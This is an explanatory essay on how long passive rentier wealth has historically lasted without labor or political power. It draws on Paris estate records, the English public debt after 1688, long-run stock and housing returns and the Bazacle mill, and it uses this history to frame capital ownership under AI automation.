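# How long passive wealth lasts without labor or political power

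## What a passive rentier is and how such wealth is lost

A rentier is someone who lives on income from property, such as rent from land, interest on loans or dividends from shares. In *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), Adam Smith divided society into people who live by wages, by profit and by rent, and wrote that only the landlords received their income with "neither labour nor care". The sociologist Max Weber, in his 1919 lecture *Politics as a Vocation*, used the word rentier more widely, including ancient owners who drew rents from slaves, medieval lords who drew them from serfs, and modern holders of shares or bonds. A passive rentier, in the strict sense, is a person or body that lives on rent, interest, dividends or guaranteed payments without working for them or managing the assets behind them. Monasteries and charitable funds can also qualify.

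A rentier holds a claim, meaning a legal right to a stream of income, such as a land title, a bond, a share or a stipend. A claim produces income only as long as other people honor it. Tenants have to hand over the rent, and courts have to act when they don't. Leverage is whatever owners can withhold or threaten to make others honor their claims, such as labor, skill, votes, force or future lending. *Position* (2026), a paper in favor of taxing AI use, applies this idea to governments, which respond to citizens whose work they need and have less reason to do so when their revenue comes from oil. The paper's further statement that most people in Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty is exaggerated, but the mechanism doesn't depend on it. A passive rentier has a claim and very little leverage, and the historical question is how long such people have kept their income.

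Some economists, including Keynes, expected passive rentiers to disappear. In *The General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money* (1936), Keynes thought a country could accumulate enough capital that it was no longer scarce, perhaps within one or two generations. Returns would then cover little more than wear, obsolescence, risk and skill, and the "functionless investor" would earn nothing for merely owning. Keynes called this the euthanasia of the rentier and expected it to happen gradually, without a revolution, but ninety years later people still earn income merely from owning capital.

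AI has revived the question. Under full automation, machines could do all work at least as well as humans and more cheaply, and most people could then live only on capital income or transfers. Beren, who blogs about AI, compares humanity in that state to an aristocracy over a working population of AIs. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, a 2025 essay with Dwarkesh Patel, the economist Philip Trammell expects capital's share of income, historically 20 to 40 percent in developed countries, to rise toward 100 percent once labor no longer limits production. Yet about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or negative wealth, and 42 percent own no stock. Growth alone may not help them. In one simulation in *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026), automation raised total consumption by 18 percent, but households with low skills and little wealth consumed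 less than they would have without it. Wages need not disappear during the transition, though. In *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, Edhan and Hellman (2026) show that near full automation, average pay in the remaining human jobs can hold steady or rise even as the number of those jobs shrinks.

### Owning, managing and ruling

There are few clean historical tests of how long passive wealth lasts, because most owners worked or managed their assets, or held political power, and many did both.

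The British dukes were passive as farmers, but they held political power because all of them sat in the House of Lords, which could block a law on land. A nineteenth-century table of the House, preserved in *The Pamphlet Collection of Sir Robert Stout*, lists 22 dukes with 2,975,717 acres and £1,862,978 in rents. They left the practical farming to tenants, whom they dealt with through professional stewards, as the historian Eric Evans describes for the great estates generally. The same table puts the dukes' official pay and similar receipts at £55,253, about 3 percent of their rents.

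Weber explained this pairing by arguing that people whose income doesn't need daily attention have time for politics and don't need a salary from it, so they tend to fill political posts wherever the work is unpaid. He thought a large industrial entrepreneur, who both owned and managed his firm, was about as free to leave it as a doctor is to leave a practice. Some businessmen still combined owning and managing a firm with politics. Rosser (2009) counts 160 members of the British Parliament of 1852–57 who were or had been directly engaged in business.

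The best evidence on people who lived off what they owned is probably from Paris before the First World War. In *Inherited vs Self-Made Wealth*, Piketty, Postel-Vinay and Rosenthal (2011) used the city's estate tax files for 1872 to 1937 to compare each person's wealth with what he or she had inherited, plus the returns the inheritance would have earned since. They classed anyone who had less than that sum as a rentier, because that person must have consumed more than his or her labor income. In their example, a Mr. Martin inherits €400,000 at age 30. At 4 percent a year, continuously compounded, this would grow to €1,328,000 by the time he is 60. He has €900,000 at that age, so he is a rentier even though he is richer than when he inherited.

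By this test, about 10 percent of Parisians were rentiers, and they owned 60 to 70 percent of the city's wealth. In 1912 the richest 1 percent left estates averaging 2.4 million francs. At a 4 percent return, an estate of that size would yield about 100 times the average labor income, while the best-paid 1 percent of workers earned less than 10 times that average.

But the test doesn't show that a rentier was passive. Mr. Martin may have had a job for all thirty years, and Piketty and colleagues say they do not know which of their rentiers worked. The men among them could also vote. The closest to a purely passive rentier in those files is probably a widow or unmarried woman who lived on securities, since Frenchwomen did not get the vote until 1944. But richer and better-connected men held the same bonds, so their influence protected her too.

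### Five ways to lose a claim

Owners lose passive wealth through expropriation, taxation, inflation or default, mismanagement, and division among heirs. Wealthy Parisians lost wealth in all five ways, most of them within about twenty years of 1914.

Expropriation is when a state or other power takes property and pays the owner nothing or well below its value. The Parisians lost mainly Russian bonds this way, when the new Soviet government repudiated them. This could equally count as a default, since the two are hard to distinguish when the debtor is a state. French private wealth fell relative to national income between 1913 and the 1920s. Piketty and colleagues attribute about a third of this fall to physical destruction and expropriation together. They attribute the rest to a fall in asset prices relative to other prices, which they explain by several factors, including rent control and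 higher taxes.

Taxation takes part of the income or the estate under a general rule, and the owner keeps the claim. Before 1914, France had no income tax, and its top estate tax rate was under 5 percent. The top rates of both taxes jumped in the early 1920s and stayed at 30 to 40 percent, sometimes higher, for most of the interwar years. Britain also raised these taxes, without a comparable shock to property, and Keynes credited income tax and death duties with significant progress against great fortunes there since the end of the nineteenth century.

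Inflation leaves the legal claim intact but reduces what it can buy. Bonds lose the most because they pay fixed sums. Between 1912 and 1927, French consumer prices rose almost sixfold, while the prices of houses and shares rose less than threefold. The average Parisian estate was worth about 120 years of average labor income before the First World War and 30 to 40 years afterward. Default is more abrupt, because the debtor stops paying.

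Mismanagement includes the owner's own mistakes, such as overspending, and the neglect or dishonesty of agents. Top Parisian rentiers who died between 1922 and 1937 had kept consuming about 80 times the average labor income, and left their heirs enough to consume only 20 to 30 times that average. Smith thought an easy income made landlords indolent and often incapable of the thought needed to foresee how a law would affect them. Hiring a manager solves part of the problem but creates another. Beren points out that an investor with small stakes in many companies has little reason to watch any one of them, and that the managers know far more about the business. Delegation can still work well for a long time. The English landowners who relied on stewards were consolidating their estates during the early Industrial Revolution.

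Division among heirs can shrink a fortune even when nobody seizes it and its owners make no mistakes. French law required equal shares for all children, so a fortune with three heirs became three smaller ones. Marriage partly offset this, because Parisian husbands and wives brought, on average, about equal inheritances to the marriage. A couple with two equal inheritances and two children passes on as much per child as each spouse received. In that case, division shrinks fortunes only when couples have more than two children or when heirs marry people poorer than themselves.

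In all five cases the owner ends up with less. Dilution, by contrast, is a fall in an owner's share of total wealth because others' wealth grows faster, and it can happen even if the owner loses nothing. Someone whose real wealth stays flat for a century while total wealth grows 2 percent a year keeps the same standard of living but ends up with about 14 percent of their original share. This hardly matters for buying food and clothes, but it matters a good deal for buying anything in fixed supply, such as land in a capital city, and for political influence. An owner can also grow richer in absolute terms while being diluted, which is what Beren expects for humans in an AI economy.

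### The arithmetic of lasting wealth

Most of these losses fit into one identity, with every term a yearly percentage of wealth:

growth of wealth = real return − spending − taxes − fees

The real return is the gain on an asset after inflation. An owner who earns a real return of 5 percent, pays 1 percent in tax and 0.5 percent in fees, and spends 3.5 percent keeps the same real wealth. For that wealth to keep up with an economy growing 1 percent a year, the owner can spend only 2.5 percent. Before 1914, France grew roughly 1 percent a year and returns were 4 to 5 percent with hardly any tax, so a rich Parisian could spend most of the return while his wealth still grew as fast as the economy. Top rentiers who died between 1872 and 1912 did about that, living on around 100 times the average labor income and leaving enough for their heirs to do the same.

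A fortune divided among several heirs must grow faster to leave each of them as wealthy as their parents. If a couple has three children and a generation lasts 30 years, the couple's combined fortune must grow about 1.4 percent a year for each child to receive as much as each parent did. If only one parent inherited, it must grow 3.7 percent a year for each child to match that inheritance.

The identity works for gradual gains and losses but poorly for a revolution, because an owner who loses everything has nothing left to compound. Modeling such a total loss requires a hazard rate, which is the chance per year that a surviving claim is wiped out. If the rate is a constant h, the fraction of claims that survive t years is (1 − h)^t.

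| Hazard rate per year | Years until half are gone | Left after 50 years | Left after 100 years | Left after 200 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 138 | 78% | 61% | 37% |
| 1% | 69 | 61% | 37% | 13% |
| 2% | 34 | 36% | 13% | 2% |
| 3% | 23 | 22% | 5% | 0.2% |

Small differences in h matter enormously over a century, and nobody living through a single decade could easily tell 1 percent from 3.

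The two calculations can be combined in an example of 1,000 families with $10 million each. They earn a real 5 percent a year, pay 1 percent in tax and 0.5 percent in fees, and spend 2.5 percent, so each fortune grows 1 percent a year. Each family also faces a 1 percent yearly chance of losing everything. After 100 years, about 366 families still have their fortunes, now worth $27 million each. The group's total wealth has fallen only from $10 billion to $9.9 billion, but the typical family has nothing. If total wealth in the economy grew 2 percent a year, even a surviving family's share of it would have fallen to about 37 percent of its original level. If the yearly chance of losing everything were 3 percent instead, only 48 families would still have fortunes, totaling $1.3 billion.

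A constant, independent hazard is a simplification. Wars and revolutions strike many owners at once, and the risk varies over time, as in Paris, which had four calm decades and then a terrible one.

### Survivorship bias

Survivorship bias is the error of judging durability only from the fortunes, markets or institutions that lasted. A historian who studied only the 366 surviving families above would find wealth that grew 1 percent a year and no confiscations, and might conclude that passive ownership is safe. Across all 1,000 families, the average growth rate was slightly below zero. Studying only the survivors therefore overstates annual growth by roughly the hazard rate.

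The same mistake is easy to make with whole countries. A country that faces a 1 percent chance of general confiscation each year still has a 37 percent chance of getting through a century without one, so one country's century without confiscation is weak evidence that its risk is low. It is strong evidence only against annual rates of about 3 percent or more, at which the chance of avoiding confiscation for that long would be less than one in twenty. The evidence is weaker still if a historian noticed the country because its property records run unbroken for a century.

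Advice drawn from lasting fortunes has the same flaw. Trammell expects the largest shares of a fully automated economy to go to those who start richest, save most, invest for long-run growth and bind their heirs to do the same. For people who start further back, the essay recommends unusually risky investments but warns that they will probably go bust. Anyone who later studied the winners would find many bold investors but have to search hard for the larger number who made similar bets and lost.

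Even the Paris files probably have this problem. More than 70 percent of Parisians who died between 1872 and 1912 left no wealth. An heir who had spent his entire inheritance would be among them, with no estate from which to reconstruct what he had received.

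## Why those with power respect or seize the property of those without it

A ruler or a majority that could take owners' property usually leaves it alone. One explanation is that owners can punish whoever robs them. Another is that robbing them would shrink the income the ruler lives on, which could in principle protect even owners who can't punish anyone.

### When seizure costs the ruler nothing

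The economist Mancur Olson gave the best-known version of the second explanation in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993). A roving bandit takes everything from a village, because the next bandit would take whatever he left. A stationary bandit, who controls the territory and comes back every year, does better by taking a fixed share of the harvest and keeping other bandits out, because peasants plant more when they expect to keep some of the crop.

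How much a ruler takes depends on how far output falls when he takes more. Suppose a village produces 100 when the ruler takes nothing, and output falls in a straight line as his share rises. If taking everything would end production, he collects the most by taking half, which gives him 25. If taking everything would cut output by 80 percent, he collects the most by taking 62.5 percent. If it would cut output by half or less, he collects the most by taking everything.

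Olson's bandit has good reason to spare people who work or manage, but very little reason to spare people who only own property, such as passive landlords. Tenants who lose their crop will plant less next year, but the land yields the same harvest whether they pay their rent to a landlord or to the state. For this reason, Smith thought the rent of land could bear a special tax better than most other incomes.

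Owners of capital are somewhat safer, because capital exists only if somebody saves. But this protects new savings better than old ones. Stasavage (2002) explains in *Credible Commitment in Early Modern Europe* that workers can respond to a higher tax by working less, while people who have already invested can't take their money back. So even a ruler who cares only about the general welfare is tempted to default on old debt in order to cut other taxes. The default does harm later if savers expect another one and stop lending.

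A ruler can avoid even that damage by robbing one group while borrowing from another. *Constitutions and Commitment* (North and Weingast, 1989) gives two medieval cases. Edward I of England confiscated the wealth of the Jews once Italian merchants were operating on a larger scale, and Philip IV of France did the same to the Templars, a religious order with large financial operations, in similar circumstances. Both groups lost the leverage they had as lenders when someone else could do the lending. Writers on AI add that the powerful may keep property rules because they need them to deal with each other, a possible restraint discussed in a later section.

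### Promises nobody can enforce

A ruler who wants people to invest will promise not to seize what they build. Once they have built it, he has less reason to keep the promise. Economists call this a commitment problem, and Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson made it central to their theory of democracy in *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (2006). In their model, poor citizens can threaten a revolution only occasionally. A frightened elite promises them money, but everyone knows it can stop paying once the threat passes. Giving the poor the vote makes the promise more believable, because they can then enforce it even when they can't threaten a revolution.

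The same reasoning applies to owners who give up power in exchange for a guarantee of their property, because the other side then decides whether to honor it. Acemoglu and Robinson also argue that landowners have more to fear from democracy than industrialists do, since no one can move land or reduce its supply when voters tax it.

A simple inequality captures the ruler's choice. Let S be what he gains at once by seizing, L the yearly loss he suffers as punishment, and r the rate at which he discounts the future. Seizing pays when

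S > L / r

Suppose a ruler can seize 100 but would lose 10 a year afterward because nobody would lend to him. That loss is worth 200 today at a discount rate of 5 percent, so he keeps his promise, but only 50 at 20 percent, so he breaks it. North and Weingast think this is why reputation so often failed to restrain early modern kings. A king who might lose his throne in a war cared much less about whether he could borrow in ten years.

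If an owner has no leverage, L is zero, so at any discount rate the ruler gains by seizing the property, unless somebody else would punish the seizure, as richer bondholders might have done for the Parisian widow. A written guarantee adds protection only if people with power want to enforce it. North and Weingast therefore call for self-enforcing constitutions, which the main parties still have reason to obey after agreeing to them.

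The theory gives only the conditions under which a claim is safe, not how many years it will last. Estimating that requires historical records of how often desperate wars occur and how often rulers seize property during them. For example, if a desperate war comes once every thirty years and the ruler seizes property in half of them, the hazard rate is about 1.7 percent a year and half of all claims are gone after 41 years.

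### Resentment of owners who no longer govern

Owners without power may also attract hatred, which makes seizing their property popular as well as easy. In *The State of Society in France Before the Revolution of 1789*, the French politician and historian Alexis de Tocqueville asked why the revolution against feudal burdens broke out in France when those burdens were much heavier in most of Germany. Peasants there could not leave the estate, and in some states they owed their lord three days' work a week. French peasants had long moved, traded and worked as they liked, but their lords still collected perpetual rents, tolls, market dues and a fee whenever land in the manor changed hands, and could usually make peasants use their mill.

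Tocqueville gave two main reasons why French peasants resented the dues they owed to lords. First, many peasants owned their land, so they bore the dues themselves, while a tenant farmer could have deducted such charges from his rent. Second, the lords no longer governed. Royal appointees and elected villagers assessed the taxes, built the schools and ran the parish, and royal officials described the lord as merely its principal inhabitant. When nobles had kept order and administered justice, people had tolerated their privileges in return. In England, where the chief landowners still ran local affairs, Tocqueville found some of the same dues and hardly any resentment.

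His evidence is better for the first reason than for the second. In a few villages, he compared property returns from 1790 with the rolls of his own day and found that there had already been half to two-thirds as many landowners before the Revolution as there were in his time. The German districts where peasants owned land, along the Rhine, also took up revolutionary ideas fastest, though their closeness to France could also explain this. For the second reason, he had little more than the contrast between France and its neighbors, which differed in many other ways.

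The political theorist Hannah Arendt argued in *The Origins of Totalitarianism* (1951) that people tolerate even oppressive power because it seems to serve some purpose, but find "wealth without visible function" intolerable. She applied this to the Jews of western and central Europe. The Dreyfus Affair, over the false conviction of a Jewish officer for treason, erupted under the Third Republic, when Jews had nearly vanished from important positions in France, rather than under the Second Empire, when their influence was at its height. By the time Hitler took power, few Jews remained in the German banks where they had held key posts for over a century.

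Arendt treated this decline only as background and said it could not by itself explain the persecution. Her caution is necessary, because the Nazis murdered millions of Jews who had no wealth to resent. Resentment is also hard to tell from opportunity, since both make an owner's position worse when he loses power. They differ mainly when seizure brings in little money, because an angry public may still demand it.

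Resentment may be a smaller danger for modern shareholders than it was for French nobles, because peasants knew the neighbor who took their tolls and grain, while hardly any customers know who receives a company's dividends. Resentment alone was also usually not enough to redistribute land, since land reform needed a government willing and able to carry it out.

### English debt after 1688

The standard test of the commitment argument is England after the Glorious Revolution of 1688, when Parliament replaced James II with William III and Mary II. North and Weingast compared government borrowing before and after the revolution. In 1617 James I borrowed almost £100,000 in London for one year at 10 percent. He paid the first year's interest, then repeatedly forced the lenders to renew the loan, and they did not get their principal back until 1628. In 1672 Charles II suspended payment on more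 than £1 million of debt (the Stop of the Exchequer).

After the Glorious Revolution, the king needed Parliament's consent to change the terms of a loan, and he could no longer dismiss judges for ruling against him. Parliament also set aside new taxes to pay the interest on each long-term loan. Government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697, or from 2–3 percent of national output to about 40 percent. The interest rate on new long-term loans fell from 14 percent in 1693 to between 6 and 8 percent by the end of the decade, and to 3 percent in the 1730s. North and Weingast concluded that lenders trusted the government because Parliament represented people with wealth and could stop the king from reneging.

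This argument compares a single country before and after the revolution of 1688, and the interest rates fit it poorly. *Institutional Reforms, Financial Development and Sovereign Debt* (Sussman and Yafeh, 2006) found that rates on British government debt stayed high and volatile for four decades after the revolution, partly because of wars and instability. These rates moved with Dutch rates, and Britain did not borrow more cheaply than European countries that protected property less. According to *Financial Developments in London*, rates for borrowers other than the Crown fell well before 1688, in parallel with Amsterdam's, and briefly reached 4 percent by 1680.

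Cox (2012), in *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?*, replied that interest rates are a poor measure of how much lenders trust a king. A higher rate gives him more reason to default, so cautious lenders mainly refuse to make large or long loans. Refused loans leave no rates in the records. The amounts lent show a much sharper break than the rates do. England had no long-term funded debt before 1693, but £1.2 million by 1695 and £29.6 million by 1715.

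Cox also measured Parliament's leverage as the discounted value of the revenue it could cut off, relative to the Crown's yearly income. It was about 7 percent under James II and 69 percent under William and Mary. Parliament had granted James most of his revenue for life, but it granted William the customs for six months at first and later for a few years at a time.

Li (2019), in *The Stop of the Exchequer and the Secondary Market*, avoided part of the measurement problem by tracking the debt on which Charles II had suspended payment. The debt's yield fell when Parliament authorized payments to resume, and went below its level in the years when Charles had paid interest. Because this was old debt, a change in the kind of loans the Crown could get doesn't explain the fall.

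The Glorious Revolution of 1688 probably did make long-term lending to the English state possible, but the case that it suddenly made all property safer is weak. The owners who became safer had just gained control of the king's money, so the episode gives no reason to think that owners without political power would be safe.

Creditors were a minority even in Parliament, where financiers made up only 10 to 15 percent of the House of Commons. Most members were landowners, who could have lowered their own taxes by defaulting. In Stasavage's account, creditors got their way by joining the Whig party, whose landowners supported them on debt and wanted their votes on religion, foreign policy and the royal succession. When the rival Tories took over the ministry in 1710 and then won the Commons, Bank of England shares fell 20 percent between July and early November. In 1711 the government converted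 short-term navy debts into shares of the new South Sea Company without giving the holders a choice.

A parliament protects owners only if they or their allies have enough votes in it. Stasavage ran a regression on long-term government loans from 1690 to 1730, allowing for the amount borrowed, inflation, lottery loans and a time trend. Interest rates were about 2 percentage points lower when Whigs controlled both houses than when Tories did. The sample is small, but the Bank's share price fits the same pattern. In France, the supporters of one 1715 plan for limited government wanted it as a way to repudiate the debt.

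Even a veto protects some claims better than others. A landowner who can block new laws keeps his land, because nothing changes when politicians fail to agree, but a bondholder needs the government to raise the money to pay him. Cox points out that when the taxes behind a loan fall short, either Crown or Parliament can cause a default by refusing a new tax. People who live on a state stipend face the same risk. English creditors reduced this risk through the privately owned Bank of England, which handled more and more of the payments to the government and could halt them if the government stopped servicing its debt.

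### Where creditors governed

*What We Can Learn From the Early History of Sovereign Debt* (Stasavage, 2015) compares interest rates on the long-term debt of 31 European governments between 1250 and 1750. Self-governing cities such as Genoa and Cologne borrowed at rates about 2 percentage points lower, on average, than kingdoms such as France and Castile. In the cities, the merchants who lent to the government often held a privileged place in it, and assemblies met frequently to supervise taxes, spending and debt. Assemblies in the kingdoms met much less often and had little say over borrowing.

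If lenders expected to lose everything in a default and wanted no reward for risk, a 2-point gap would mean the yearly chance of default was roughly 2 percentage points higher. The true difference was presumably smaller, because kings often paid late or in part and lenders do want a reward for risk.

Creditors' power may not fully explain why city-states borrowed more cheaply than kingdoms. City-states were also small enough for assemblies to meet often, so comparing them with kingdoms can't separate the effect of their institutions from the effect of being a city. Stasavage argued in *Small States Big Credit* (Books and Ideas) that wealth alone is a poor explanation, because kingdoms had rich cities too and some city-states kept borrowing cheaply after their economies stagnated. He also said that political change within a city affected its access to credit. This is better evidence of the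 effect of institutions because it compares a city with itself.

Early modern Italy fits the argument less well. Chilosi's *Risky institutions* (2014) found that parliaments mattered little for borrowing costs there, and that republics governed by their creditors may have paid them a significant markup. Creditors in power can use it to get higher returns as well as reliable payment. Other citizens bore much of the cost, because the cities relied heavily on indirect taxes that hit the poor hardest. The cities with the best credit often had the most closed governments, and some eventually became "rentier republics", in the words of the publisher's summary of Stasavage's *States of Credit*. Stasavage suggests that in the nineteenth century, too, parliamentary control improved a state's credit only while few people could vote.

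Foreign bondholders are closer to owners without political power, since they have no vote in the country that owes them money. In *Institutions, reforms and country risk*, Sussman and Yafeh (2000) studied Japanese government bonds traded in London between 1870 and 1914. Investors did not immediately react to most of Japan's new institutions, but they saw the bonds as significantly safer once Japan adopted the gold standard. Japan's victory over Russia also improved its ability to borrow. These investors did have one kind of leverage, because Japan wanted to borrow again.

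## What long-run market returns show about passive investors

Stock and housing records cover many more owners than the small group of foreigners who bought Japanese bonds in London, and they go back about 150 years, through two world wars. Shares and housing in today's rich countries have each returned about 7 percent a year after inflation. But an owner who lived on that return instead of reinvesting it would have seen little growth, and the average comes mostly from countries where private property survived.

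### How economists measure long-run returns

The return on a share over a year is the change in its price plus the dividend, as a percentage of the price at the start. For a house, rent takes the place of the dividend. Removing inflation gives the real return:

real return = (1 + return) / (1 + inflation) − 1

If a share rises from 100 to 104 in a year and pays a dividend of 5, its return is 9 percent. With inflation at 3 percent, the real return is 5.8 percent. Economists multiply the yearly results together to get growth over decades, assuming that the owner reinvested every dividend in the same market at no cost.

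*The Rate of Return on Everything, 1870–2015* (Jordà, Knoll and colleagues, 2017) measures returns on shares, housing and government debt in 16 countries. Its share prices come from exchange lists, newspapers and company reports, and its housing returns combine house prices with rents, net of maintenance and management costs. An index of companies chosen in hindsight usually overstates returns by 0.5 to 1 percentage point a year, so the paper mostly uses either all listed shares or the largest companies as of each year.

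Closed exchanges cause a similar problem, since exchanges tend to close in wars and revolutions, when shareholders are losing the most. Jordà and colleagues filled these gaps in the price record with prices from trading outside the exchange, or compared the prices of shares that traded both before and after the closure. Portugal's exchange closed after the 1974 revolution, and by 1977 the shares that survived had lost 91 percent of their real value, while the value of the whole market fell by 98 percent. German shares lost 62 percent during the First World War. Counting all the closures lowers the average return across the 16 countries by only about 0.1 percentage points a year, because long closures were rare. For Portugal and Germany alone, it lowers the average by about 1 point.

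The figures still overstate what investors earned. They leave out a few years of hyperinflation, when nobody can match share prices to consumer prices accurately, and they don't subtract investors' taxes or trading costs. A buyer and seller together pay about 7.7 percent of a house's value when it changes hands, which comes to almost 0.8 percentage points a year for someone who moves every ten years. Property taxes cost up to another percentage point a year.

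### Shares and housing since 1870

Shares returned an average of 6.9 percent a year after inflation, and housing returned 7.1 percent. But these are simple averages of yearly returns, and a long-term owner earns the compound rate, which is lower whenever returns vary. Someone who gains 50 percent one year and loses 50 percent the next has an average return of zero but ends up with a quarter less money. The compound return was 6.6 percent for housing but 4.7 percent for shares, whose returns varied about twice as much. Over a century, 100 units would grow to about 79,000 at 6.9 percent and to about 9,900 at 4.7 percent. Government bonds, which inflation hit harder, compounded at about 2 percent.

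Most housing belongs to the people who live in it, which makes it a less ideal asset for a rentier than it seems. The rental income attributed to these owners is an estimate of what they would otherwise have paid a landlord, and they can't spend it on anything else. Landlords usually pay more tax than owner-occupiers do, and they have to manage the property or hire someone to do it.

A family that spent its rents or dividends saw its capital grow slowly, if at all, because most of the return on housing and shares came as income. House prices rose only about 1 percent a year faster than consumer prices, so most of the return on housing was rent. Dividends likewise made up most of the real return on shares, especially before the 1980s.

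Returns also differed widely between countries. Shares averaged 10 percent a year in Finland but only 3.2 percent in France, which fought both world wars on its own soil and nationalized many companies after the second. Part of the difference may be luck. In *Long-Run Asset Returns*, Chambers, Dimson and colleagues (2023) recommend long samples because they give more reliable averages. But shares are so volatile that even a century of data from one country gives an average with a margin of error of about plus or minus 4 percentage points.

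American shares compounded at 6.6 percent a year after inflation from 1900 to 2025, according to the best-known long series, in UBS's *Global Investment Returns Yearbook 2026* (Dimson, Marsh and Staunton, 2026). That was enough to turn $1 into $3,296 of constant purchasing power. Shares beat bonds and bills in all 21 countries with unbroken records.

The American figure is a poor guide to what an owner in 1900 could expect, because nobody knew then that the United States would grow from one of several large stock markets into 62 percent of the world total. Dimson and colleagues also compared developed with emerging markets, using the classifications of the time. Before adjusting for inflation, they found that $1 grew to $28,402 in developed markets and $4,404 in emerging ones. Emerging markets did better after 1960, so their whole shortfall dates from before then.

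Even successful markets had falls that could ruin someone living on capital. Shares and bonds have each lost more than 70 percent of their real value several times since 1900, though a mix of 60 percent shares and 40 percent bonds never lost more than 50 percent. Suppose a rentier with 100 units spends 4 a year, and a crash reduces the fortune to 30. If the rentier keeps spending 4, the money runs out in about ten years, even if the market then returns a steady 5 percent a year. An index can recover from such a crash because nobody is spending from it.

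### Markets that closed for good

The 16 countries that Jordà and colleagues studied are all rich today. They include countries that lost wars, but none where a revolution permanently abolished the stock market. *Global Stock Markets in the Twentieth Century* (Jorion and Goetzmann, 1999) covers 39 markets, including some that had closed. From 1921 to 1996, American share prices rose 4.3 percent a year after inflation, the most of any country, while the median for the other countries was 0.8 percent.

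These figures leave out dividends, so they understate what shareholders earned. But for a rentier who spent the dividends, price growth is the right measure of how the capital changed. Over 75 years, that capital would have grown to about 24 times its original value in the United States and 1.8 times in the median country.

A world stock index grows more slowly when it includes markets that failed. *A Century of Global Stock Markets* (NBER, 1997) summarizes an earlier version of Jorion and Goetzmann's paper, in which the index rose 5.35 percent a year when they counted each market only since its last interruption. It rose 4.74 percent a year when they included failed markets and assumed that owners there had lost half their money. Over 75 years, 1 unit would grow to 50 at the first rate and 32 at the second.

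Assuming a loss of only half was generous, and the published paper raised the figure to 75 percent. Białkowski and Ronn (2014), in *Financial Markets in the Face of the Apocalypse*, argue that the loss should be 100 percent for Russia after 1917 and China after 1949, because both revolutions ended shareholders' property rights entirely. The new communist governments in Russia, China and Eastern Europe paid investors no compensation, according to Global Financial Data's *Four Centuries of Financial Markets*. Trading in Shanghai stopped in 1949, and the present exchange opened in December 1990. An index that joined the two periods would credit the shareholders of 1949 with gains on companies they had never owned.

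A shareholder could not easily have told from falling prices whether his market would disappear or recover. Markets that later disappeared fell by 27 percent in the year before they closed, but markets that closed and later recovered also fell, by 16 percent. Shareholders as a group also could not have escaped by selling, since every seller needed a buyer.

Critics faulted early work by Dimson, Marsh and Staunton, like other studies of surviving markets, for leaving out failures such as Russia, according to CFA Institute's *What Price Risk?* They have since added more markets. The 2025 edition of their yearbook covers 35, but only 23, including Russia and China, have histories going back to 1900, according to UBS. The other 12 start in the second half of the twentieth century, after the worst period for many owners.

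Shareholders can also lose part of their wealth over long periods. Anarkulova, Cederburg and O'Doherty (2022), in *Stocks for the long run?*, estimated how often a diversified shareholder in an ordinary developed country would lose money over 30 years. They used a bootstrap simulation, drawing at random from the returns of 39 developed countries between 1841 and 2019. The investor ended up with less real wealth than at the start in 12 percent of the simulations.

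The 12 percent estimate is imprecise because even the longest record contains only five separate 30-year periods, and wars and depressions hit many countries at once. But such losses do happen in rich, peaceful countries that respect property. Japan had the world's largest stock market at the end of 1989, and its shareholders lost 21 percent in real terms over the next 30 years, according to the three economists' 2021 summary for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance. That figure is calculated with dividends reinvested. A rentier who spent them would have lost more, so the chance of a real loss for someone living on shares is probably well above 12 percent.

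### The Bazacle mill

The history of the Bazacle company of Toulouse, in southern France, comes closer than any index to showing what living on dividends was like over the centuries. The company began in 1372 and milled grain for most of its history. Le Bris, Goetzmann and Pouget collected its share prices and dividends up to 1946, when the French state nationalized it. Their paper, *Testing Asset Pricing Theory on Six Hundred Years of Stock Returns*, describes it as the earliest documented shareholding corporation.

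The company paid out all its profits, so shareholders received their whole return as income and left nothing to finance growth. The real dividend yield averaged slightly more than 5 percent a year and real share price growth was close to zero, so the total real return was also about 5 percent. That is near the compound return on shares since 1870, although the company operated in a very different economy for most of its life. Its price and dividend records are nearly complete from 1532. *600 Years of Stock Returns* (2017) notes that the company's governance stayed stable until 1815 and its technology until 1888, despite several disasters.

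One unit of money reinvested at 5 percent a year from 1372 to 1946 would have grown to more than a trillion units, more than any mill in Toulouse could have absorbed. A small investor can reinvest everything for a long time, but owners as a class can't do so for centuries at the same return unless the economy grows as fast as their wealth.

The Bazacle is strong evidence that a passive claim can pay a steady income for a very long time, even through the French Revolution. But it is a single company, and economists study it because it lasted. Its shares changed hands, so the owners in 1946 may have had no connection to the founders. An income that stayed flat in real terms would also have shrunk relative to average income once the French economy began to grow quickly.

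### Returns and economic growth

If the return on wealth (r) is higher than the growth rate of the economy (g), owners can spend part of their return and still keep their share of the economy. Thomas Piketty made this comparison famous in *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2014). Owners must reinvest a fraction g / r of their return. With a return of 6 percent and growth of 3 percent, that fraction is half.

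Jordà and colleagues found that from 1870 to 2015 wealth returned an average of 6.0 percent a year, while the economy grew 3.0 percent. Their measure of wealth combined shares, housing, bonds and bills, weighting each by its total value. The return exceeded growth in 13 decades and fell below it only in the two that contained the world wars. In peacetime the gap averaged 3.8 percentage points.

These returns include most wartime losses but not investors' taxes. Piketty estimated that r had exceeded g for most of history, but that in the twentieth century it fell below g once he deducted taxes and wartime losses. The two findings are compatible because taxes can reduce a return from above growth to below it. Suppose an owner earns a real return of 6 percent and pays 35 percent tax. A tax on the real return alone would leave 3.9 percent, but governments usually tax the whole return, including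 the part that only makes up for inflation. With inflation at 4 percent, close to the average in these data, the tax would leave a real return of about 2.5 percent, which is less than growth. Most owners paid less tax than this, because few governments tax the rent that homeowners save or the rise in a share's price before the owner sells.

A return on capital (r) greater than the economy's growth rate (g) means that owners could have kept their share of the economy if they had saved enough and the state had not taxed them too heavily. It doesn't show that they kept it, and in many countries they had little control over the taxes.

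### One hundred units over a century

This example shows how spending, fees, taxes and closed markets affect an investor's wealth. The investor puts 100 units into shares, split equally across 23 countries, and every market earns 4.7 percent a year after inflation. Each deduction is a yearly percentage of wealth.

| Case | Growth per year | Value after 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| All returns reinvested | 4.7% | 9,880 |
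| After fees of 0.5% | 4.2% | 6,120 |
| After fees and tax of 1% | 3.2% | 2,330 |
| After fees, tax and spending of 2.5% | 0.7% | 201 |
| The same, with a total loss in 2 of the 23 countries | 0.6% | 183 |

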